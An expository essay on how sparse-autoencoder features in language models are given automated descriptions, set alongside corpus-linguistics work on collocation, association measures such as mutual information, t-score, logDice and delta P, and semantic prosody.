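# Words and their usual contexts in the description of language-model features

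## How features inside a language model get their descriptions

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To study how a model works inside, researchers split its internal state into features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation, a single number, researchers can measure on every token of a text. Features don't come with names, so a labeler, which can be a person or another model, reads snippets of text on which the feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. These snippets are called the feature's exemplars. Many papers call the description a "label" or "explanation".

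Suppose a feature's exemplars all contain the words "I'm sorry, but" followed by a refusal, such as "I can't help with that" or "we are unable to refund tickets". One reader describes the feature as "apologies" and another as "refusing a request". Both descriptions fit every exemplar, so the exemplars can't show which is right. The descriptions differ on other texts. A feature that detects apologies should be active on "Sorry the parcel came late, it was my mistake" and inactive on "No, I won't write that for you", while the reverse should be true of a feature that detects refusals.

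The same problem can arise with any phrase that has usual contexts, meaning the topics, attitudes, text types and activities in which it mostly occurs. Corpus linguists call the attitude that a phrase takes on from these contexts semantic prosody. If a labeler sees a phrase only in its usual context, the feature could be responding to either the phrase or the context. Whether the labeler can tell which from the exemplars depends on how they were collected.

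### From an internal state to features

For each token, each layer of a model computes a vector x, a long list of numbers called the layer's activations. Single neurons, each of which contributes one number, are poor units to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own combination of neurons.

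A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites x as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Its first half computes the feature activations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W has one row for each feature. Multiplying that row by x measures how far x points in the feature's direction, b adds a fixed offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. If the row for the "sorry" feature gives 3.1 on some token and the offset is −2, the activation is 1.1. On a token where the row gives 1.4, the sum is −0.6, so ReLU turns it into 0 and the feature is inactive.

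The second half rebuilds the internal state from the activations:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here d₁ is the direction that belongs to feature 1, d₂ the direction of feature 2, and so on, while c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum small, with each direction held to length one:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term grows as the copy gets worse. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) allows directions of any length, so its penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

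Later SAEs keep this basic design but enforce sparsity differently. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) sets an activation to zero unless it passes a threshold, which training adjusts for each feature, and its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token. For Qwen3-8B, its SAEs turn 4,096 numbers per token into about 65,000 feature activations, nearly all zero.

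None of these objectives refers to meaning. Training rewards reconstructing x with few active features, and where two things always occur together in the text, one feature for both may well score better than two. People have to find out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### The pipeline, step by step

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) published an open pipeline that shows the usual steps. They first ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an open collection of training text, through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly.

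For each feature, they then picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. The pipeline puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths after each snippet. For the invented feature, the labeler would see "I'm sorry, but" in brackets, perhaps with the highest strength listed for "sorry".

The labeler was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. It was instructed to describe the patterns in the examples concisely and not to list possible interpretations. If both readings fit in the "sorry" case, the labeler therefore has to drop one or blend them. The prompt also includes a worked example with three idioms, among them "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This answer describes both wording and attitude, but the part about sentiment is a guess from the contexts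 provided, because the example includes no gloomy idiom on which the feature is inactive.

In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, tests the description by predicting which other snippets, or which tokens in them, activate the feature. When Paulo and colleagues compared versions of the pipeline, they gave the scorer 100 snippets with the feature active and 100 without it for each feature. The snippets without it usually come at random from the corpus. Few random snippets contain an apology or a refusal, so "apologies" and "refusing a request" could both score well for the same feature.

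### Why models now write most descriptions

Early interpretability researchers manually examined the data that activated each feature, according to *Semantic Regexes* (2025). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a course summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and based each description on the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly.

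Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons got one that reached 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they were "simply describing a correlation". The paper credits one of its authors, Leo Gao, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the descriptions were too broad. A later example from the research group EleutherAI illustrates this problem. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad because it omits the context.

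In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues extended the method from neurons to SAE features, with Anthropic's model Claude as the labeler. One author also judged 162 features and neurons by hand, without being told which were which.

SAEs have since grown too large for people to describe every feature by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on any one token, and about 65 percent never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The first Gemma Scope release, from Google DeepMind (2024), contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Its successor, by McDougall and colleagues, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models with SAEs of 16,000 and 256,000 features, and adds SAEs of up to a million features on four layers of each model. The largest Qwen-Scope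 set for a single model has about 131,000 features on each of 48 layers, or more than six million in total. One person spending ten minutes on each feature would need roughly five hundred working years to describe those six million.

Language models can write feature descriptions for very little money. In July 2024 EleutherAI put the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later reported a cost of $200 per million features for writing the descriptions alone. In their tests, descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person earned similar scores. By that measure, using models instead of people lowers quality little, if at all, though the comparison doesn't show how often all three make the same mistake.

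### What decides which text a labeler reads

A feature's exemplars depend first on the corpus they are drawn from. The invented feature's exemplars will be mostly refusals if the corpus is chatbot logs and mostly apologies if it is private letters. Developers use chat data as well as other text. McDougall and colleagues, for example, trained their SAEs on text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3, then trained them further on chat data for the versions of Gemma that follow instructions. A feature that is never active on the corpus has no exemplars. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in one SAE with 131,000 features were never active in their RedPajama sample, compared with only 1 percent on the Pile, another large text collection.

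Snippet length limits how much context a labeler can use. Bricken and colleagues tested descriptions on snippets of nine tokens, and the settings for *np_max-act*, a labeling method on the public feature-browsing website Neuronpedia, specify 24 tokens around the point of highest activation. When a snippet contains a refusal, the request may be hundreds of tokens earlier, and the labeler then has to infer it from the reply. Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in snippet length barely changed the scores, but they expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those for later work.

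Marking tokens draws the labeler toward particular words. EleutherAI's version can mark only the tokens whose activation exceeds a chosen share of the highest activation, so raising the threshold could shrink the bracketed part of a snippet from "I'm sorry, but" to "sorry". Neuronpedia's method shows the labeler the single most active token as well as the snippets, and requires a brief description. Its recent descriptions include "office" and "exclamation mark", and three features on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B are all described as "cute". Any of these descriptions may be correct, since some features do respond to one word in any context. Neuronpedia's variant *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes, which gives the labeler some evidence from outside the snippets.

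A feature's description can also depend on whether the labeler sees only the strongest exemplars or a sample of all of them. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons with several unrelated uses appear to have only one when a reader looks at the top examples alone. Paulo and colleagues give an example of a feature whose description changed with the sample. From the top exemplars, the labeler wrote that the feature stood for the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From exemplars across the whole range of activation, it wrote that the feature stood for words for separation in space or time, or for "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The wider sample thus showed that the feature also followed a string of letters. The scorer sorted 74 percent of snippets correctly with the first description and 93 percent with the second.

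Sampling widely can also make a description worse. For another feature, the top exemplars led to "descriptions of food or events where food is involved", which was 89 percent correct. The wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which was 54 percent correct, little better than guessing. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a compromise from other researchers, who sort strongly activating texts into five groups by similarity and write one description for each group. Grouping would help with the "sorry" feature only if the collected texts included some apologies without refusals or some refusals without apologies.

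Even with all these settings fixed, chance strongly affects which features score best. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the pipeline on two models, changing one choice at a time. When they drew new random snippets from the same corpus, the ten best features on three of their four scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as random picks would. For one score on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of snippets accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the design of the SAE for less than 7 percent. Average scores barely changed, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that changing the corpus has little effect on the median.

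The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures of wording and meaning, so much of the instability may lie in the scoring. But those measures might rate even "apologies" and "refusing a request" as similar. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of exemplars and how they chose them, the number of random draws, the labeler model and a measure of stability. Their checklist omits snippet length and marking, the settings that most directly control how much context the labeler gets and which words stand out.

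## Collocation: how linguists measure which words occur together

A labeler who reads forty snippets with one word highlighted does much the same job as a corpus linguist, who studies language using large collections of real text. Corpus linguists line up the occurrences of a word and read the text around each one. They also count the neighboring words to find which ones occur near it more often than chance predicts, a tendency they call collocation. In letters from companies, for example, "sorry" probably collocates with "inconvenience".

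### From Firth to Sinclair

Linguists studied habitual word combinations before there were computers. Stubbs (2007) mentions Charles Bally's 1909 work on French and Harold Palmer's 1933 *Report on Collocations*. The British linguist J. R. Firth proposed collocation as a technical term in 1951, in a passage that Stubbs (2013) quotes: "One of the meanings of night is its collocability with dark".

Firth (1957) wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" about the word "ass", in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. In his view, part of the meaning of "ass" is that it follows "you silly" and "don't be such an". Similarly, "cows" occurs with "milk". Tigresses also produce milk, but people rarely write about it, so for Firth the collocations alone distinguish the meanings of "cows" and "tigresses".

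Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?* (2022) that Firth distinguished collocation from context. His famous line about the company a word keeps refers to the words near it. He called the wider setting the "context of situation", which includes the people involved, what they say and do, the objects around them and the effect of their words. For example, "sorry" near "inconvenience" is a collocation, while a shop refusing a refund is a context of situation. Collocation statistics count only words, so they can detect a refusal only through the words people use to refuse.

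Firth briefly instructed researchers to collect all the collocations of a word in one kind of text, sort them into a small number of groups, and then choose definitions to fit the groups. He was vague about how near two words must be to collocate and which forms of a word count together. He also had little patience with counting, and complained of "the piling-up of trivialities to be treated statistically".

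John Sinclair, a student of Firth's, counted collocations in 135,000 words of spoken text with Susan Jones and Robert Daley. They had to decide how much text around each word to search and which statistical test to use. Their 1970 report circulated among a small group of academics and came out as a book only in 2004, as *English collocation studies* (Krishnamurthy, Sinclair and colleagues). According to Zethsen's *Corpus-based cognitive semantics*, Sinclair was arguing by 1996 that people choose only a few words independently of the words around them.

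### Nodes, spans and concordance lines

Linguists call the word under study the node. They search a fixed stretch of text on each side of it, the span or window, and any word they find there is a collocate. A concordance line is one occurrence of the node together with some of the text around it. Four invented lines for "sorry" might look like this:

```
parcel came late, and we are very  sorry  for the inconvenience this caused
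      thank you for writing. I am  sorry  but we cannot refund opened items
        it was my mistake and I'm  sorry  I shouted at you
              the garden was in a  sorry  state after the storm
```

With a window of four words on each side, "inconvenience" is a collocate of "sorry" in the top line, but "parcel" is too far away. The "sorry" in the bottom line means "pitiful", but a program that matches strings of letters counts it with the rest.

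The right window depends on what the linguist wants to know. One word to the left is enough to find the adjectives that directly precede a noun, while four or five words on each side is usual for looser associations (Brezina, McEnery and Wattam 2015). The *Glossary of Corpus Linguistics* gives the usual limit as four words between the two words being studied. Some linguists drop the fixed window and count words in the same sentence, or words with a grammatical link such as a verb and its object.

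### A worked example

Take an invented corpus of one million words of business letters. "Sorry" occurs 500 times and "inconvenience" 200 times. The window is four words on each side, eight in total, and "inconvenience" falls inside it 40 times. To judge whether 40 is a lot, a linguist first works out how many to expect by chance:

E = f(node) × f(collocate) × window / N = 500 × 200 × 8 / 1,000,000 = 0.8

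Here f is a word's frequency and N is the size of the corpus. The 500 occurrences of "sorry" have 4,000 places around them. In a randomly shuffled corpus, each place would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of holding "inconvenience", so we would expect to find the word there 0.8 times. The observed number, O, is fifty times that.

Three common measures turn these numbers into a score:

Mutual information = log₂(O/E) = log₂(50) = 5.6

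t-score = (O − E)/√O = 39.2/6.3 = 6.2

logDice = 14 + log₂(2O/(f(node) + f(collocate))) = 14 + log₂(80/700) = 10.9

Mutual information is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word pair's observed count (O) to its expected count, so each extra point means the ratio has doubled. The t-score is the difference between the two counts divided by √O, a rough estimate of how much a count of that size varies by chance.

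*A Lexicographer-Friendly Association Score* (Rychlý, 2008) introduces logDice, a measure designed for people who write dictionaries. It is based on the Dice coefficient, which reaches 1 if the two words never occur apart. The coefficient is usually tiny and awkward to read, so Rychlý took its logarithm and added 14, the maximum possible score. The formula doesn't include the corpus size, N, so if the same counts came from a corpus ten times as large, logDice would stay at 10.9, while mutual information would rise from 5.6 to 9.0.

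Programs don't all compute E in the same way. The *association-score-functions* manual page for RKorAPClient, a package that queries corpora, defines E as an expected frequency adjusted to the window. Rychlý's formulas for mutual information and the t-score leave the window out. Without the adjustment, E in the example falls to 0.1 and mutual information rises to 8.6, so scores from different programs may not be comparable.

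### Why the measures disagree

Two more invented collocates of "sorry", "the" and the misspelling "inconvience", show how much the rankings can differ. "Inconvience" occurs just twice in the corpus, both times near "sorry".

| Collocate | Frequency | O | E | Mutual information | t-score | logDice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inconvenience | 200 | 40 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| the | 60,000 | 400 | 240 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
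| inconvience | 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |

Each measure ranks a different word highest. Mutual information favors rare words because their expected frequency is close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio even when O is only 2. The t-score can never exceed √O, so a word that occurs near the node twice can't score above about 1.4, even if it occurs nowhere else. A very common word can get a high t-score from a modest excess over chance. LogDice is high only when the pair makes up a good share of the occurrences of both words. "The" gets a low score because it mostly occurs away from "sorry", and the misspelling gets one because "sorry" mostly occurs without it.

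Real data show the same pattern. Rychlý ranked the collocates of the verb "break" in the British National Corpus, counting words within five places on either side. The top three by t-score were "the", the full stop and the comma. The top three by mutual information were "spell-wall", "deadlock" and "hoodoo", two of which occurred near "break" no more than five times. The Dice coefficient, which gives the same order as logDice, ranked "down", "silence" and "into" highest, with "leg" close behind, and these are the collocates a dictionary writer would want. The comparison covers only one verb, though, and Rychlý judged the lists by eye.

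Researchers often combine measures or set cut-offs, such as a mutual information of at least 3 and at least five co-occurrences. Gries and Durrant (2020), in *Analyzing Co-occurrence Data*, describe such cut-offs as practical stopgaps with little theoretical basis. They also doubt that any single measure is best for every purpose. When Durrant reanalyzed 19 tests of how well foreign learners knew English collocations, raw frequency and the t-score predicted the results much better than mutual information did, though their correlations with the results were only about 0.25. Ellis and colleagues had similarly found that frequency predicted how quickly and accurately learners processed phrases, whereas mutual information predicted how native speakers performed.

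None of these scores measures how evenly the pairs are spread across the corpus. If 30 of the 40 cases of "sorry" near "inconvenience" came from one company's template letter, every number in the table would stay the same. Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, therefore wants linguists to weight any association score by how evenly the examples are spread.

### Attraction in one direction

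None of the three scores changes if the linguist swaps node and collocate. Most association measures are symmetrical in this way, but the relation between two words often isn't. In the invented corpus, "inconvenience" is a better clue to "sorry" than the reverse, because 20 percent of the occurrences of "inconvenience" have "sorry" nearby (40 of 200), while 8 percent of the occurrences of "sorry" have "inconvenience" nearby (40 of 500).

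Gries proposed a measure from the psychology of learning, ΔP (delta P), that keeps the directions apart:

ΔP = p(outcome | cue present) − p(outcome | cue absent)

The cue is the given word, and the outcome is the word to be predicted. Subtracting the second probability corrects for how often the outcome occurs without the cue. In the example, this correction is less than half a percentage point, so ΔP is about 0.20 when "inconvenience" is the cue for "sorry" and 0.08 when "sorry" is the cue for "inconvenience".

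Gries and Durrant use the example of the verb "regard" and the pattern in "they regarded it as a threat". In a corpus of British English, 80 of the 99 uses of "regard" had this pattern, as did 607 of the 138,565 uses of other verbs. ΔP from verb to pattern is therefore 80/99 − 607/138,565, or 0.80. In the other direction it is only 0.12, because many other verbs also occur in the pattern. Mutual information gives a single value, 7.3, for both directions.

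In a fixed expression, one word can predict the other much better than the reverse. The word after "according" is almost certainly "to", but "to" is a weak predictor of the word before it. In "of course", the second word is the better predictor, and in "bona fide" each word predicts the other. Gries calculated ΔP, which measures how well one word predicts the other, in both directions for 262 two-word units from the spoken part of the British National Corpus. The two values differed by at least 0.5 in 68 of these units, but in only 8 of 237 randomly drawn word pairs. Strong asymmetry thus seems to be much more common in set phrases than in other word pairs.

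The direction of an association also matters when someone infers a context from a phrase. For example, nearly all refusals in a chatbot's logs might contain "sorry", even though most uses of "sorry" there are plain apologies. A symmetrical score would show a strong link but wouldn't indicate whether "sorry" is good evidence of a refusal.

### From single words to classes of words

A word may have few strong collocates and still have predictable neighbors, if they all belong to one class. Linguists use the term "semantic preference" for the tendency of a word or phrase to occur with words from one topic or class. The object of "commit" is nearly always a crime or something else that society disapproves of, such as "murder", "adultery" or "sin". Zethsen notes that "large" goes with words for quantities and sizes, such as "number", "scale" and "amounts". In *Semantic preference and semantic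 prosody re-examined*, Bednarek (2008) cites "entirely", which often accompanies words for absence or for a change of state, as in "entirely alone" and "entirely new".

A word's usual collocates can depend on grammar. "Sheer" goes with words for size or force in phrases like "the sheer weight of numbers", but with words for persistence after a preposition, as in "through sheer persistence". Near-synonyms can also have different collocates. A Lancaster University page on corpus methods cites Church and colleagues' study of press reports, in which "strong" collocated with "currents", "believer" and "supporter", and "powerful" with "tool", "weapon" and "symbol".

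A computer can count pairs of words, but a person has to decide what a group of collocates has in common. Bednarek stresses that labels such as "strong emotion" are the analyst's own. People are most likely to disagree about whether collocates are good or bad, as they must judge for "cause" and "set in", which usually occur in negative contexts. Stubbs once classed "activists", "leftwing" and "students" as negative collocates of "intellectuals" because many circles would take them that way, but other readers would take them as neutral or as praise.

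Collocates also change with the type of text. Bednarek reports Walker's comparison of "responsibility for" in two corpora. In the Bank of English, a general collection, the phrase occurred with bombings, murders and a kidnapping. In a corpus of business English, it occurred with budgets, products and decisions. Someone with only one corpus could easily conclude that the phrase is about admitting to violence, or about job descriptions, depending on the corpus. Firth had expected such differences, and spoke of the "restricted languages" of science, sport, law and other fields. Brunila and LaViolette see this idea as a forerunner of what linguists now call register.

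Even in a single corpus, one spelling can have several sets of collocates. Bednarek separated the literal uses of "short-sighted" in the British National Corpus from the metaphorical ones. The literal uses occurred near "eyes", "glasses" and "mole", and the metaphorical ones near "selfish", "politicians" and "profit". An automatic list would have mixed the two sets. The Cobuild collocations dictionary on CD-ROM mixed the collocates of "guilty" in this way, listing "feel" alongside "verdict" and "manslaughter".

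### Reading concordance lines

To sort out such mixtures, linguists go back to the lines. They usually take a random sample, since a common word has too many lines to read and the first hundred a program displays may all come from a few documents. One routine is to read a few dozen random lines, write down the patterns, and repeat with fresh batches until one adds nothing new. Sorting the lines alphabetically by the word just before or after the node helps because it groups repeated phrases.

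Stubbs (2004) describes the uses of "persist" found through such reading. The things that persist are unpleasant, such as fears and problems, and often medical, such as symptoms and headaches. A time expression often follows, like "for up to six weeks". When a person persists in something, it is often difficult or unwelcome, and the person continues despite opposition. A list of collocates would contain "symptoms" and "weeks" without showing that they belong to the same pattern.

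Critics object that a concordance cuts the text off wherever the screen ends. Stubbs replies that, empirically, the evidence for a word's meaning often lies within a short span. The word "dealings" is an exception. Partington's study of it, quoted by Dilts and Newman (2006) in *A note on quantifying "good" and "bad" prosodies*, found strikingly few judgmental words right next to the noun. Only the wider text made it clear that "dealings" generally refers to something unattractive or dishonest.

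Dilts and Newman complain more broadly that linguists could agree on how many lines to read, how to sample them and how much text to include, but haven't, which makes studies hard to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues later asked for similar details about feature descriptions.

Linguists do this work because they distrust their intuitions about how people use words. Zethsen argues that collocation is too pervasive for native speakers to notice its extent by introspection, though some corpus findings confirm what people already thought. Mollin compared co-occurrence counts from the British National Corpus with the answers people gave when asked which word a given word brought to mind, and the two often failed to match. Gries suspects this is partly because the measures were symmetrical, while people in such tests go only from the given word to the answer. When Michelbacher and colleagues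 used directional measures on 61 pairs, the results matched the direction of people's associations for about 80 percent of them. People's associations therefore reflect usage to some extent, but not reliably enough to replace counting.

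## Semantic prosody: the attitude a phrase takes from its usual contexts

Some phrases occur mostly near words for bad things, and others mostly near words for good things. Such a phrase seems to acquire an attitude, called its semantic prosody. The term comes from the study of speech, where the pronunciation of a vowel can depend on the sounds next to it. Linguists mostly agree on which phrases seem to acquire an attitude, but disagree about whether it belongs to the word, to a longer pattern that contains the word, or only to the surrounding text.

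### The classic cases

In 1987 John Sinclair observed that the subjects of the phrasal verb "set in" generally "refer to unpleasant states of affairs". Hauser and Schwarz (2023) give "rot", "decay", "malaise" and "despair" as examples. "Happiness set in" is grammatical, but people seldom write it. Louw and Chateau (2010) point out in *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century* that only some of the uses Sinclair studied fit the pattern. The same two words express no attitude in "a novel set in Paris".

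Bill Louw brought the term "semantic prosody" into print in 1993 and credited it to Sinclair. His examples included "utterly", "bent on" and "symptomatic of", which all tend to go with something bad. The book *Semantic Prosody* lists "ridiculous", "disgraceful" and "miserable" as words that often follow "utterly". For "symptomatic of", Bednarek quotes a line about "the financial malaise affecting all authorities". In her line for "bent on", the count of Champagne is bent on integrating independent lordships into his own network. This example is harder to judge, because "integrating" isn't a negative word and the reader has to decide whether the count's plan was bad.

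The best evidence for semantic prosody concerns "cause". In 1995 Stubbs examined it as a noun and a verb in two corpora totaling 1.5 million words. Ebeling, in *Semantic prosody in a cross-linguistic perspective*, reports that around 80 percent of the uses were negative, 18 percent neutral and 2 percent positive. The 120-million-word Cobuild corpus gave similar figures. In a corpus of web pages, the ten most frequent collocates to the right of "cause" include "problems", "death", "damage", "pain" and "cancer".

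Stubbs found that "provide", by contrast, usually goes with things people want. In one of Bednarek's examples, the organizers of an air show promise that a display team will "provide a grand finish". "Cause a grand finish" would sound odd or sarcastic.

Dilts and Newman complain that linguists rarely explain how they decide which collocates are good and which are bad. The problem is small for "cause", since few people would call death or cancer good, but it is larger for "bent on".

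### Two definitions

In the narrow definition, semantic prosody is a favorable or unfavorable attitude that a linguist infers from a phrase's collocates. The linguist lists the collocates, sorts them into good, bad and neutral, and sees which group is largest. Louw described semantic prosody as "a consistent aura of meaning" that a form takes from its collocates. He also required the collocates to form a coherent set, which makes prosody hard for a program to identify.

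Sinclair came to use the term for something broader. In his model, a unit of meaning is usually longer than a word and has a core, such as "budge", surrounded by several layers. "Budge" usually has a negative nearby, as in "won't budge". The things that won't budge are typically doors, jar lids and obstinate people, and this is the unit's semantic preference. The prosody is the speaker's reason for choosing the phrase. In Stubbs's account, people use "budge" to express annoyance after several failed attempts.

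Sinclair analyzed "true feelings" in the same way. The phrase follows a verb of expression and a possessive such as "his" or "her", and the whole unit conveys reluctance or inability, as in "he could never show his true feelings". Every unit has a core and a prosody, while the other layers are optional. According to Sinclair, speakers choose the prosody first, and this choice guides the rest of the wording. A prosody in this sense needn't be good or bad, and one of his examples is an informal invitation.

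The same word can have opposite prosodies under the two definitions. Hauser and Schwarz class "lack" as positive, in line with the narrow definition, because the things people lack are usually good, such as skills, power and knowledge. They also note that "he lacks skill" is a negative statement. Under Sinclair's definition, "lack" would presumably have a negative prosody, since people use it to point out a shortcoming.

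Ebeling traces some of the confusion to early papers in which Sinclair and Stubbs themselves used "prosody" loosely to indicate good or bad. Morley and Partington later tried to connect the two definitions by treating danger, difficulty and uncertainty as kinds of badness. A linguist can then first label a phrase positive or negative and use its semantic preference to make the label more specific.

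### Prosody, connotation and literal meaning

"Cause" literally means to make something happen, and "produce" can mean much the same. If literal meaning determined prosody, a word and its translation should have the same prosody. Ebeling tested this on about 2.6 million words of English and Norwegian texts, with translations in both directions. In a pilot study, translators had used 19 Norwegian verbs for 83 instances of the verb "cause". None of the common equivalents was as negative as "cause". The most common one, "få", roughly "get", typically occurs in neutral contexts. "Føre til", which means "lead to", leans toward bad contexts, but less than "cause" does.

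In other cases, a word and its translation have similar prosody. Other linguists found that Portuguese "causar" and Danish "forårsage" are about as negative as "cause". But English "impressive" is usually favorable, while Partington found that Italian "impressionante" goes with neutral or unfavorable words about half the time. So a reader can't tell from a word's literal meaning alone which attitude usually goes with it.

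Connotation is closer to prosody, but it is an attitude attached to the word itself, as with "horrible". One way to test for it is to ask people how pleasant the word is on its own. When Warriner and colleagues did this on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), "cause" scored 5.13, close to the midpoint. By that test, "cause" has no connotation, even though its prosody is negative.

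Not all linguists define semantic prosody this way. Bednarek uses the term for connotations of all kinds, including any that native speakers can't report, and calls a word's tendency to occur with good or bad collocates a semantic preference. In her terms, "soothe" has a negative preference, because people soothe pains and fears, but probably a positive prosody.

### Does the attitude pass from neighbors to the word?

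Together, the early papers by Louw and Stubbs suggest a three-step argument. First, a word occurs mostly with bad things. Second, through repetition, the word takes on some of their badness. Third, the word brings that attitude into new texts, so a writer who applies it to something good is either being ironic or revealing a hidden opinion.

The corpus counts support the first step for words like "cause". Whitsitt disputed the second step in 2005. He pointed out that "alleviate", "heal", "relieve" and "soothe" also often occur with unpleasant words, yet "alleviate" hasn't become unpleasant. Bednarek adds "tackle", which usually goes with problems but, if anything, has a favorable connotation. The table shows that we can infer little about the attitude a word expresses from its collocates alone.

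| Word | Typical objects | Attitude to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| cause | damage, death, pain | bad |
| ease | pain, poverty, suffering | good |
| tackle | difficult problems | good |
| lack | skills, power, knowledge | bad |

Partington had already allowed for such cases in a footnote. He wrote that a word doesn't take on the attitude of the thing it goes with if it opposes or reduces that thing. Easing pain, for example, is good because pain is bad. This exception covers "alleviate" and "ease", but it weakens the original argument, because a linguist must already know that "ease" means making something less severe, which can't be learned by counting the word's good and bad neighbors.

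The idea that meaning rubs off also implies a change over time, which a corpus from a single period can't show. Stubbs suggested in 1995 that "cause" was close to having negative connotations even out of context. Linguists who compared Early Modern English with present-day English found that the negative associations of "cause" did develop over time. But they located the pattern in constructions (recurring combinations of words and grammar), so their findings don't show that the word absorbed the attitude by itself.

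Other cases also suggest that prosody depends on the construction. Louw found that the prosody of "build up" can depend on whether the verb has an object, as in "she built up a business", or not, as in "debts built up". In a sample of scientific English, Louw and Chateau found 22 instances of "bring about". The eight active instances occurred mainly with words like "energy" and "change", while the fourteen passive ones were more often negative and included disease, setbacks and bottlenecks. The numbers are small, but a list of collocates that ignored grammar would not have shown this difference.

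Zethsen offers a more moderate version of the second step, arguing that some words occur in the same context so consistently that the context becomes part of their meaning, and that linguists should therefore study units longer than a word. This view is close to Sinclair's. It avoids much of Whitsitt's objection because the attitude belongs to the whole unit and doesn't have to pass from one word to another. Bednarek criticizes Whitsitt for concentrating on transfer between words and largely ignoring Sinclair's definition.

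### Irony and hidden opinions

Louw's main evidence for the third step came from collocations that clash. In one recording, a speaker said that links with fifteen British departments were "symptomatic of the University of Zimbabwe which has such a high reputation". Because "symptomatic of" usually introduces a problem, Louw concluded that the speaker really thought the university badly needed British help. But the phrase is the listener's only evidence, and the speaker may have chosen the wrong word.

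Clashes can also involve something other than good and bad. Sinclair observed that "border on" introduces states just beyond what is normal, such as the obsessional. He predicted that people would take "borders on the normal" as ironic, because it implies that normality is unexpected.

Sometimes the attitude belongs to someone other than the writer. Hunston's example is a careers teacher who "tried to condemn her to a life of nursery nursing". Many people would be happy with that job, and "condemn her to" shows only that the woman in the story wasn't. In Monica Ali's novel *Brick Lane*, a visitor prepares to fend off an "onslaught of hospitality". Bednarek read 30 lines with "onslaught of" from the British National Corpus and found 24 clearly negative, so the phrase does clash with "hospitality". Ali uses the clash to make fun of the visitor, who says she can't stay and then stays to gossip.

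A clash between a word's usual attitude and its context often creates no irony or insincerity. A blurb for Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* praises his style and voice as "totally modern". Linguists have classed "totally" as a word with mainly negative collocates, but Bednarek finds no irony or hidden criticism here. If the word always carried a negative attitude, the praise should sound at least slightly insincere.

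Hunston re-examined semantic prosody in 2007. In her view, it is the consistent function of a unit across many texts, and co-occurrence alone isn't enough to establish it. She noted that linguists often use these patterns to explain their own reactions to a particular text, or to predict how others will react. That requires a further inference, because a count across thousands of texts shows what usually happens, and any one text may be an exception. She also warned that concordance lines from very opinionated texts need particular care, because the opinions can come from the texts as a whole and have little to do with the phrase.

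### The same word in different kinds of text

In work that Bednarek reports, O'Halloran found that "erupted" has a positive prosody in sports reporting and a negative one in hard news. A stadium might erupt after a goal, for example, while violence erupts in a city. A reader who sees only "the crowd erupted", without the surrounding text, can't tell whether the writer approves. Both patterns are regular, so averaging them and calling the word neutral would be misleading.

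Scientific prose is the difficult case for "cause". Hunston suggested that linguists should attribute a negative prosody to the word only in cases that involve human self-interest, and gave counterexamples from *New Scientist*. Louw and Chateau responded with data from several corpora. In the academic section of a large American corpus, which contains 26,461 instances of forms of "cause", the ten nouns most strongly linked to the word all name bad outcomes, starting with "damage", "death" and "disease". A search for synonyms of "good" near the word found none.

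But science and technology make up only one of nine categories in that section. Louw and Chateau also searched about a million words of writing on the physical sciences by native English speakers. The most frequent collocates of "cause" there included "error", "problems" and "damage", but also "change", "flow", "pressure" and "magnetic". Another was "interference", which a general reader would probably call bad, but which in physics is an ordinary term for what happens when waves meet.

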